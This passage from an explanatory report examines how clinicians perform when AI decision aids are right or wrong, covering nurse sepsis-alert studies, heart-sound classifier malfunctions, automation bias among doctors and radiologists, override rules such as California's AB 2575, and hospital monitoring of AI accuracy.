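- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were having an emergency and low ratings to those who were not. They did not have to choose a treatment.

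Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm did poorly on some patients whom people judged easily without it, so each might have made up for the other's weaknesses. But people went along with the algorithm when it was wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that people performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

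### What a fall of more than 100% means

Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, because nobody can be right less than 0% of the time. These percentages instead compare the change in people's concern with how well they distinguished emergencies from other patients when they had no AI. In simplified form:

change in performance = (gap with AI − gap without AI) / gap without AI

The gap is the average concern for emergency patients minus the average concern for the others. If people without AI rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, the gap is three points. A 60% improvement widens it to 4.8 points. A 96% fall shrinks it to about a tenth of a point, so people can hardly tell the two groups apart. A 120% fall makes it −0.6, so people are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger. A nurse who visited patients in order of concern would then tend to see those patients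 before the emergencies.

The reported figures are the two ends of a range, and most predictions on a ward would presumably have milder effects. But the 108% loss at one end is nearly twice the 60% gain at the other. If every prediction had one of these two effects, people would do better on average without the AI once more than about 36% of predictions were misleading. Below that share, the average would favour the AI even though people would still do much worse with it on the misleading cases.

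### Why the annotations did little

Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away".

The bar was prominent, but it also answered the question that participants had to answer themselves. To use the annotations, they had to work out what a raised heart rate or an abnormal blood test meant for the patient and then combine several such facts. People who have already seen an answer may read those facts as support for it. Annotations shown without a prediction also improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others, but by less. This suggests that highlighting can also mislead, presumably by drawing attention away from the data that matter. A further experiment could show the same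 percentage in small grey type to test how much of the effect came from the red bar's appearance.

The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong. The researchers found no sign that participants were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. If this interpretation is right, telling nurses to concentrate harder will not help much. Asking nurses for their rating before the bar appears, a form of cognitive forcing, seems more promising, but the researchers did not test this.

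A 2023 experiment also found that a biased AI made clinicians less accurate whether or not they received an explanation of its output. The California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in health care, summarises the results. Clinicians used X-ray images to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time alone, 76–78% with a carefully designed AI and 62% with a systematically biased one.

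In practice, staff may not see the explanation. Clinicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) found their sepsis system's risk score hard to interpret. The system's designers had provided the weight of each factor in the prediction, but too deep in the interface.

### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method joint activity testing. Their laboratory began developing it in 2020, mainly for medicine and defence. Testers choose cases in which the AI performs well, moderately well and badly. They measure how people perform on each kind of case with and without the AI, and report the results for each kind separately. An average over all cases can hide a serious problem, as this invented ward of 1,000 patients shows.

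| How well the AI does | Patients | Correct judgements without AI | Correct judgements with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 640 (80%) | 736 (92%) |
| Middling | 160 | 120 (75%) | 120 (75%) |
| Badly | 40 | 36 (90%) | 12 (30%) |
| **All patients** | **1,000** | **796 (79.6%)** | **868 (86.8%)** |

Overall accuracy rises by about seven percentage points, so a hospital might reasonably decide to buy the system. But among the 40 patients for whom the AI does badly, nurses misjudge 28 with the system and four without it. These patients were the easiest for nurses to judge unaided.

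Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error causes. The aid prevents 96 errors in the first group and causes 24 in the last. If the prevented errors were unnecessary checks and the new ones were missed emergencies, the aid would do more harm than good as long as one missed emergency is worse than four unnecessary checks, which most patients would surely say it is.

A random sample might not reveal this problem either, because 50 of these patients picked at random would include only about two from the last group. Testers therefore have to look for cases that the AI handles badly and include more of them than a ward would normally see. They can still estimate overall accuracy by weighting each group by its real frequency. A performance requirement could set a threshold for each group. For example, it could require that nurses with the aid do no worse than nurses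 without it on the cases where the AI fails.

The researchers also warn against relying on patches, because correcting the errors found in testing may introduce new ones, and no test covers every patient. They want evaluations to help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody anticipated. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people how its picture of the world is wrong, even when it has not detected the error. A display can partly do this by showing the data behind a prediction. If the last blood pressure reading is two hours old, a nurse can see that the prediction may be out of date, even if the software treats the reading as current.

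Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and it requires people who know how to design the cases. According to AI Frontiers, the researchers are developing software and a simplified guide to make the testing easier. The expense is a weak reason to skip the test for a system that will score every patient in a hospital, but a small hospital could hardly run one on its own. The developer should probably run the main test, and each hospital could then run a smaller set of cases with its own staff.

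### Students at a screen and nurses on a ward

The experiment was unusually large for this kind of research. The laboratory's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants, and Rayo says the larger size gives the team high confidence in its findings. But 97% of the participants were students. Although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced nurses would respond. Even if all 12 had recognised a particular wrong prediction, as many as 22% of such nurses might still miss it (95% upper confidence limit).

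The 462 participants could produce more than 4,600 ratings, but those ratings concerned only ten patients. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that misleading predictions can badly distort judgement than it is evidence of how large the effect would be on another ward.

Participants also had no patient to examine. A nurse at the bedside can notice that someone is confused, in pain or struggling to breathe, and might resist a wrong prediction more often. But a nurse with several patients and constant alarms has less time to look. The experiment is closer to remote monitoring, where staff must judge patients from a screen. The researchers built the display for the experiment, though they describe it as representative of tools in use. A hospital should still test its own display, because a prediction shown less prominently might have a smaller effect.

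The evidence on experience is mixed. The researchers argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Tajima's *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses who assessed skin damage around wounds. Correct advice multiplied their odds of being right by ten, which would raise someone from 50% accuracy to 91%. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy, but it affected staff with longer experience less. Both findings could be true, because recognising damaged skin is a different skill from predicting an emergency.

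Tajima tries to turn experience into a requirement for AI reliability. The simulation uses the formula:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI reliability)

In the model, reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI, and it is higher for novices and for complex tasks. For a novice doing a highly complex task, the AI has to be right at least 89% of the time to keep the error rate below 10%. Applying Tajima's equation to a nurse with ten years' experience lowers the figure only to about 88%.

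Hospitals should not use these figures in their purchasing rules. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with AI reliability from experiments in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates, but assumed the effect of experience. The formula also assumes that nurses are always right when they don't follow the AI. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and tests some alternative assumptions. Once somebody has measured how nurses actually respond, a hospital could usefully set a minimum AI reliability for each combination of experience and task.

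### When the nurse is right but lacks authority

Participants in the Ohio State experiment could give any rating they liked, but Adam Hart, the emergency nurse in Nevada, had to disagree with a senior colleague when he refused to give fluids after a sepsis flag. According to Scientific American, the flag appeared while Hart was listening to the ambulance report, and he had not yet examined the patient when the charge nurse first told him to start fluids.

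Hart objected to the treatment in the hospital's protocol, so he needed the authority to pause the protocol and a quick way to reach someone who could prescribe something else. A button for changing the sepsis score would not have solved his problem.

He reached a physician only because one overheard the argument. A hospital could rely less on luck by letting nurses withhold a treatment they believe is dangerous and requiring a prescriber to respond within a stated time, such as three minutes. This would set a performance requirement for the prescriber as well as the nurse. The hospital would also need a rule for when nobody answers, because a patient with sepsis could deteriorate while waiting.

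A test that measures only whether nurses notice bad advice will overestimate how often the treatment changes. Suppose nurses recognise 80% of unsound recommendations, refuse 60% of those after a charge nurse insists, and reach a prescriber in time in 75% of the refusals. The treatment would then change in only 36% of cases (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75). Training nurses to recognise every unsound recommendation would raise this to 45%, while getting them to refuse every one they already recognise would raise it to 60%. A realistic simulation should therefore include someone playing the charge nurse.

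### Whether nurses can change the score

The nurses' union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Among nurses in facilities that use scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Among those in facilities where devices assess things such as pain and wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change the result.

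These figures come from a union that was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and its members may not be typical of American nurses. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reported the first figure as 40% of all respondents who could not override predictions. But the question covered only facilities with such scores, and it asked about modifying them. Whether nurses can modify a score may not determine whether they are free to disregard it or have to follow the protocol it triggers.

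Letting nurses overwrite scores may not be the best solution. If a nurse replaces an AI's 80% risk with 20%, the next nurse may never learn that the AI gave a different figure. A better record would include both figures, the nurse's reason for the change, and which figure determines the patient's care. It would also help the hospital find out later whether the nurses or the AI tend to be more accurate.

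Some scores affect the nurse's workload as well as the patient's treatment. Half the respondents to the union's survey said their employer used algorithms to measure how ill patients were and predict how many hours of nursing they would need. Of these, 69% said the results did not match their own assessments. The survey cannot show whether the nurses or the algorithms were right. But if a score underestimates the work and nobody on the ward can correct it, the nurses will have less time to check all their other decision aids.

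At UC Davis Medical Center in California, nurses could not question a sepsis model's results without a doctor's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Healthcare Brew cites. A doctor's review may be sensible when a nurse wants to withhold treatment. But if nurses need permission only to disagree, following the AI is easier, especially when the doctor is busy. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, an interviewee describes nurses having to enter an acknowledgement when a sepsis alert appears. An acknowledgement records that a nurse has seen the alert, but not whether they agree with it.

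Hospitals can also leave it unclear how quickly staff must respond to an alert. UC Davis introduced a chest sensor called BioButton in a cancer unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that when nurses asked how soon they had to respond to its alerts, managers had few clear answers. She said nurses often noticed the sickest patients' problems before the device detected them. After a pilot, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because it saw no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

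The response time matters because every alert takes a nurse away from other patients. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each alert from a central monitoring team. If a nurse received ten alerts in a shift and spent six minutes on each, they would take an hour. One nurse there estimated that about half the alerts were false alarms. At that rate, about 30 minutes of the hour would go to patients who did not need it.

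### California's failed protection for overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected health workers who override an AI. The version the State Assembly analysed in April required employers to tell workers that they could override an output when their professional judgement called for it. Under that version, employers could not punish a worker solely for overriding the AI or for relying on it, and developers and hospitals could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden a harmful output.

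Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions about clinical standards when handling retaliation complaints. On the same day he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care.

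The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the vetoed bill as preventing hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This is a serious concern, because a nurse might carelessly ignore a correct sepsis alert. But the April text prohibited punishing a worker solely for an override, so hospitals could presumably still have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine the patient. The governor's objection also seems solvable, since a panel of clinicians could advise the Labor Commissioner on whether an override was reasonable.

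Without such protection, a nurse in Hart's position must rely on existing professional rules and the employer's goodwill. AB 1979 might help, depending on what counts as a reasonable step. A policy stating that nurses may use their judgement would be easy to write but might change very little. It would be much more convincing to show in simulations that nurses refuse unsound recommendations and that prescribers respond in time.

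Responsibility after an error is also unsettled. Wells and Park, whose report draws on focus groups with nurses, write that employers often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool is wrong. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two evaluated nurses working with a live system, and the review identified no study of accountability or redress after an AI error.

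## Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier: whether people notice and override

In a laboratory experiment, doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Their own accuracy fell from 81.5% to 58.3%, and only one in eight mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse. Asking half of them to judge each recording before they saw the AI's answer did not help. In other trials, doctors handled bad advice better when they could adapt it, or when a warning appeared beside the doubtful case.

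The Ohio State experiment tested nurses on separate good and bad predictions. During a malfunction, someone also has to realise that a system they had good reason to rely on has stopped working.

### Forty recordings and an AI in decline

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 German-speaking participants: 18 final-year students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Participants were told in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They listened to each recording on headphones, saw two graphs of the sound, and classified the recording as normal or abnormal. They could replay it as often as they liked, and they made the final classification themselves.

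Twenty-four participants saw the AI's recommendation before the recording. The other 24 first gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, also gave the researchers a measure of unassisted performance.

The researchers edited the recommendations by hand to control the errors. Each block of ten recordings contained five normal and five abnormal ones.

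| Block | AI reliability | False alarms | Missed abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. (The paper states that each block contained "the same ten trials". This presumably means that every participant received the same ten, since the researchers selected 40 recordings and piloted them to make the blocks similarly difficult.)

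### What the participants missed

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct only when they overrode the AI. The 58.3% therefore directly measures w, the probability of deciding correctly when the aid is wrong. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and a participant who realised that every recommendation was wrong could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite.

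Participants also did worse than the AI alone while it was working well. In the first block, the AI scored 90%, but participants using it scored 81.5%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error.

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18, or 37.5%. That figure may overstate how many noticed, because the question suggested that something had changed.

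Cognitive forcing made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw it first. The effect of this order changed significantly across the blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is imprecise. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse with cognitive forcing to 2 points better. This is good evidence that cognitive forcing did not help these participants, but only weak evidence that it harmed them.

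More than a third of the participants were still students. The study found no effect of experience, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule one out. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall, but accuracy before the AI's advice stayed stable in the group that recorded it, which suggests that tiredness explains little. The mismatched sound and graphs are a bigger problem, because nobody can tell how much of the last block's result they caused. A doctor with a real patient would also have a medical history and other test results, and could examine the patient.

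### Why a failing AI is hard to notice

A doctor who does not know the right answer can detect a malfunction only through disagreements with the AI. If the doctor's unassisted accuracy is h, the AI's reliability is r, and their errors are independent, the share of recordings on which they disagree is:

disagreement = h·(1 − r) + (1 − h)·r

The table assumes that h is 75%.

| AI reliability | Disagreements in ten recordings | Because the AI is wrong | Because the doctor is wrong |
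|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

When the AI's reliability falls from 90% to 60%, the doctor disagrees with it only one or two more times in ten recordings, which is about as much as the number varies by chance. While the AI works well, the doctor is wrong in three out of four disagreements. A doctor who has learned this will reasonably assume that further disagreements are usually their own mistakes too.

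The participants' ratings fit this explanation. People in the group that judged first became less confident in their initial classifications, although these were as accurate as before. Their confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, and their trust in the AI only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to question themselves and not the AI.

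Doctors may not notice an AI's errors even when they learn how patients fared. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly classified patients with a fictitious disease as more or less sensitive to a treatment. In one, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, and the doctors failed to notice. They did no better than laypeople in an earlier study. Outcomes help only if someone compares them systematically, which a busy doctor can rarely do.

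### Trained doctors and planted errors

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's registration, as copied by MedPath, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

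Doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making the AI optional did not protect them either.

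Training did not prevent the damage. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. No group worked without AI either, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

Zwaan and colleagues argue that this result is an ordinary effect of misinformation. In their view, doctors who receive a plausible falsehood make more mistakes whatever its source, so the result is not evidence of anything special about automation. The trial did not test this explanation, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

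A study of breast screening did make a similar comparison. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion that came either from an AI or from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. These readers were apparently more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague, which supports Zwaan's side of the argument. (Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms.)

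Doctors may accept a wrong output because they defer to machines in particular, or because they believe any plausible statement that they cannot quickly check. The distinction matters little for a performance requirement, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way, but it affects the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to machines, warning them about AI might help. If they believe any plausible statement, they need a faster way to check it.

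### Does judging first help?

The best evidence for cognitive forcing comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, people who recorded their own judgement first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer, compared with people who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was good, judging first did not significantly reduce the odds of a correct answer, although the estimate was lower (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13).

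The teachers had to choose both a plan and a reason for it. A written reason gives someone more to compare with the AI's reasoning than the word "abnormal" alone. This might explain why the procedure helped the teachers but not the doctors, though no trial has tested this. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that some work has found that cognitive forcing worsens automation bias.

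Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also offers limited protection when that answer is wrong but looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

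When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the sources at random, the questions with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways. Even so, FDA asks that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and doctors who read the sources and find them persuasive are doing what it hopes for. Tests of such software should therefore include wrong answers with sources that appear to support them.

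Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better when a customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. The doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the AI going second to 7.6 points in favour of it going first). But the doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first.

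One reason may be that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's analysis. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such influence would make a second opinion much less useful, but developers could easily prevent it by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

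This trial contained no planted errors, so it shows which order helps when the AI is usually right, but not which order catches more mistakes. On present evidence, hospitals have no good reason to expect that putting the AI second will by itself make doctors safer.

### Improving on a poor recommendation

The heart-sound task allowed only two answers, so participants could not accept part of a recommendation the way doctors can when deciding on treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical care doctors on up to six difficult sepsis cases. The doctors chose a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), much the same decision that divided the staff treating Adam Hart's patient. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible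 combination.

The AI had performed well overall on the records of 6,928 patients, but worse on some kinds of complex cases. In the experiment, always following its single recommendation would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Doctors who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077), but doctors who saw the recommendation did much better than the AI would have alone.

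Doctors did this partly by adjusting the AI's advice. The researchers arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluid dose on one axis and vasopressor dose on the other. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. When the recommendation was good, they chose these adjacent treatments less often than doctors without AI did. Some still deferred too readily. Doctors with AI chose its exact plan 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided doctors did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

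Two less directive formats did no better. Doctors who saw two or three options to consider chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose it 42.9% of the time. Several doctors were frustrated by conflicting options. These results suggest that a list of options may not protect people from bad advice, although the AI in this trial did not provide evidence for and against each option.

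Surgeons in a smaller experiment had less success. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises a study in which 19 surgeons looked at still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays from a mock AI suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions, but also 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6%). Their overall accuracy was 65.4%. If these figures all cover the same decisions, about 69% of the suggestions were correct, and the surgeons would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every one.

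Surgeons might catch more errors in a real operation than when looking at a still image, because they could see the tissue move and feel it. But they would have less time and couldn't undo a cut.

### Two definitions of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight might count as successful if the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the doctor alone. The trials show that a doctor and an AI can easily meet one of these criteria while failing the other.

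| Trial | AI alone | Together | Beat the AI? | Matched unassisted people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, first block | 90% | 81% | No | No shortfall reported |
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis, AI first (Everett) | 87% | 85% | No | Yes (75% alone) |
| Sepsis, one recommendation (Sivaraman) | 32% | 56% | Yes | Yes (47% alone) |
| Surgical overlays | About 69% | 65% | No | Not measured |

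The criterion of beating the AI becomes easier to meet as the AI gets worse. At zero reliability, a doctor meets it by getting a single case right, so a hospital that used only this criterion would record a success in the block where participants did worst. Matching the unassisted doctor becomes easier as the AI improves, even if the doctor using the AI makes poor use of its advice.

There is reason to doubt the doctor's contribution if the doctor and AI together do no better than the AI alone, and reason to switch the AI off if they do worse than the unassisted doctor. When the AI malfunctions, the comparison with the unassisted doctor is more urgent. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* describes an argument by Rodman and Zwaan (2026) that also uses unaided human reasoning as the baseline.

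According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. Based on the heart-sound figures, if a system alternated between its reliability in the first block and its total failure in the last, adding the participants would raise average accuracy only if the system failed completely more than about 13% of the time. This assumes that nobody would switch off the failing system.

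### A warning beside the doubtful case

Only one of these trials tested a safeguard against planted errors in medical advice and found a benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendation. Half of the doctors also received a nudge that reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating and light were based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

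The nudge raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are not strictly comparable.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, but the traffic light probably had most of the effect. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also received an accuracy figure, and it did not help them notice the malfunction. An accuracy figure from validation stays at 96% even when the system is performing badly, while a traffic light can turn red for a single patient.

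The light can warn doctors of a mistake only if the three other models detect it. Researchers put the errors in this trial into the advice deliberately, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. Doctors might trust the mistake more as a result, judging by how the dermatologists responded to apparently supportive sources. The next trial should use errors that a model has actually made and report how often doctors accept the ones with a green light.

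### Moving malfunction detection to the organisation

One doctor sees too few cases to detect most malfunctions, but a hospital can pool cases from many doctors. Suppose 50 doctors each classify ten recordings a week, and each is right 75% of the time without the AI. They would disagree with a 90% reliable AI on about 150 of the 500 recordings, and with a 60% reliable one on about 225. Chance would typically shift either total by only about ten, so a hospital that counted disagreements would easily notice the change.

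This works only if the doctors record their judgement before they see the AI's. Otherwise some will follow its errors, and the count of disagreements will understate the problem. Judging first did not help participants make individual decisions, but it could still help a hospital discover that its AI has failed. In the Everett trial, cases took about a minute longer when doctors judged first, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital could limit any extra time by asking for independent judgements on a random sample of cases.

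A rise in disagreements between doctors and the AI does not show which of them has changed, so someone also needs to check which answers are right. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has called normal. Suppose specialists recheck 50 of an AI's outputs each week, and the hospital investigates if they find ten or more errors. If the AI is 90% reliable, this would cause a false alarm about one week in 40. If reliability fell to 60%, the check would almost certainly detect the drop in the first week. But if it fell only to 85%, the check would have about a one in five chance of detecting the drop each week, so patients could be exposed to the extra errors for a month or more.

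Random checks would also miss a failure confined to a small group, such as infants with one rare defect. Schlicker and colleagues propose monitoring tools that track changes in how common a condition appears to be, as well as changes within particular groups of patients. They also propose that doctors share responsibility for malfunctions with hospitals and developers, who can more easily see a pattern across thousands of cases than a doctor under time pressure can.

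Few hospitals seem ready for organised monitoring of their AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of a shared monitoring service for radiology, describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of harm. The case for organised monitoring is also mostly statistical so far, and none of these trials compared hospitals that monitor their AI with hospitals that do not.

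Detecting a fault only helps if someone acts on it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends central monitoring and a named person responsible for finding the cause when performance falls. It also recommends that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital cannot switch off a system if its staff have forgotten how to work without it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that organisations track how often clinicians override a system and whether alerts lead to completed follow-up.

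Monitoring cannot protect the first patients affected by a fault, or a patient who receives an isolated wrong answer from a working system. Doctors still need to catch individual errors, and there is stronger evidence that the traffic light helps them do this than there is for a training course or a change in the order of advice. Doctors also need training to understand what a system can and cannot do, but a hospital should not treat attendance as evidence that they will catch mistakes.

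A requirement for the heart-sound classifier could divide the work between the hospital and its doctors. The hospital would have to detect a fall from 90% to 60% reliability within a week and suspend the system within a day of confirming the fall. Doctors using the classifier would have to judge the recordings it gets wrong at least as accurately as they do without it. The participants in the experiment did not meet that standard, even though they could replay the recordings as often as they wanted.

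## Radiologists and endoscopists: experience, error-catching and lost skill

When an AI suggested the wrong rating for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists gave the right one more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists, but still got most of these cases wrong. In a larger study of chest X-rays, experience did not predict who would benefit from AI. Hospitals therefore have better reason to test how each person responds to good and bad advice than to rely on years of experience. They may also need to repeat the test, because experienced endoscopists in Poland who had started using AI found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before.

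### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

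The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The last two columns show joint accuracy, calculated from those figures as r·c + (1 − r)·w.

| Experience | Suggestion right (c) | Suggestion wrong (w) | Joint accuracy at 90% AI reliability | Joint accuracy at 99% AI reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 73.7% | 79.1% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.7% | 80.7% |
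| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 78.6% | 81.9% |

The most experienced readers lead the least experienced in overall accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when the AI is 90% reliable and by 2.8 points when it is 99% reliable. When the AI's suggestion is wrong, the lead is still 26 points, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might underestimate how much experience matters with a highly reliable AI. In 10,000 mammograms, an AI with 99% reliability would make 100 wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers would misjudge about 80 of those cases, and very experienced readers about 55.

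These projections are probably optimistic because they assume that people would catch the same share of errors when one suggestion in 100 is wrong as they did when 12 in 40 were. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not transfer directly to a working product. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment cannot show how well the same radiologists would have read alone.

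In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans both with and without AI. Of 30 scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

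In the mammography experiment, experience also protected most clearly against false alarms. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow a category that was too high. Such errors lead to unnecessary tests, while a category that is too low can leave a cancer untreated, so a requirement should set a separate threshold for each kind of error.

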